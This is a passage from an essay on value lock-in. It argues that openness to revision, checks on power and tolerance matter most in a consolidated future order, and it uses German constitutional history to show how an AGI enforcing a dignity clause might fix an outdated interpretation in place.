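In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far, so he does not expect it to change them much in future.

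Political culture would still matter even if open reflection led everyone to the same values, because someone has to allow the reflection. For example, if open reflection had a 50% chance of leading everyone to the same values, a culture with an 80% chance of allowing it would have a 40% chance of reaching those values, compared with 10% for a culture with a 20% chance of allowing it.

### The habits that would count for most

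Openness to revision therefore seems the most valuable feature to carry into a consolidated order. If reflection would lead people to the same values, openness lets them get there, and if it wouldn't, they can at least correct mistakes they come to regret.

Checks on power matter almost as much as openness and are more urgent, because an unchecked ruler can end openness whenever he likes. The case for building checks into AI systems early rests mainly on reasoning about whose cooperation a ruler would still need. It has little direct evidence, because no government has yet replaced its soldiers and clerks with AI.

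Tolerance matters most if several cultures survive side by side, as they would under a treaty or behind secure borders. It makes a party easier to bargain with, but it can also reduce that party's share, as the bargaining example shows. The evidence that tolerance lasts is weak. In the towns Voigtländer and Voth studied, a prejudice survived for six centuries, but it would be a leap to assume that tolerance lasts as long.

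Openness also needs some limit. In March 1933 the German parliament used its power to amend the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority, to let Hitler make laws without its approval. In response, West Germany's 1949 constitution barred amendments to a few principles, including human dignity and democracy. An AGI that enforced such a clause could make it nearly unbreakable.

An AGI enforcing a constitution's dignity clause would still have to decide what the clause meant. In 1957 West Germany's constitutional court ruled that imprisoning men for having sex with men was compatible with the constitution. In 2017 the German parliament annulled the convictions. The wording of the dignity clause had not changed, and an AGI that had interpreted it by asking the drafters of 1949 might still be enforcing the earlier answer.
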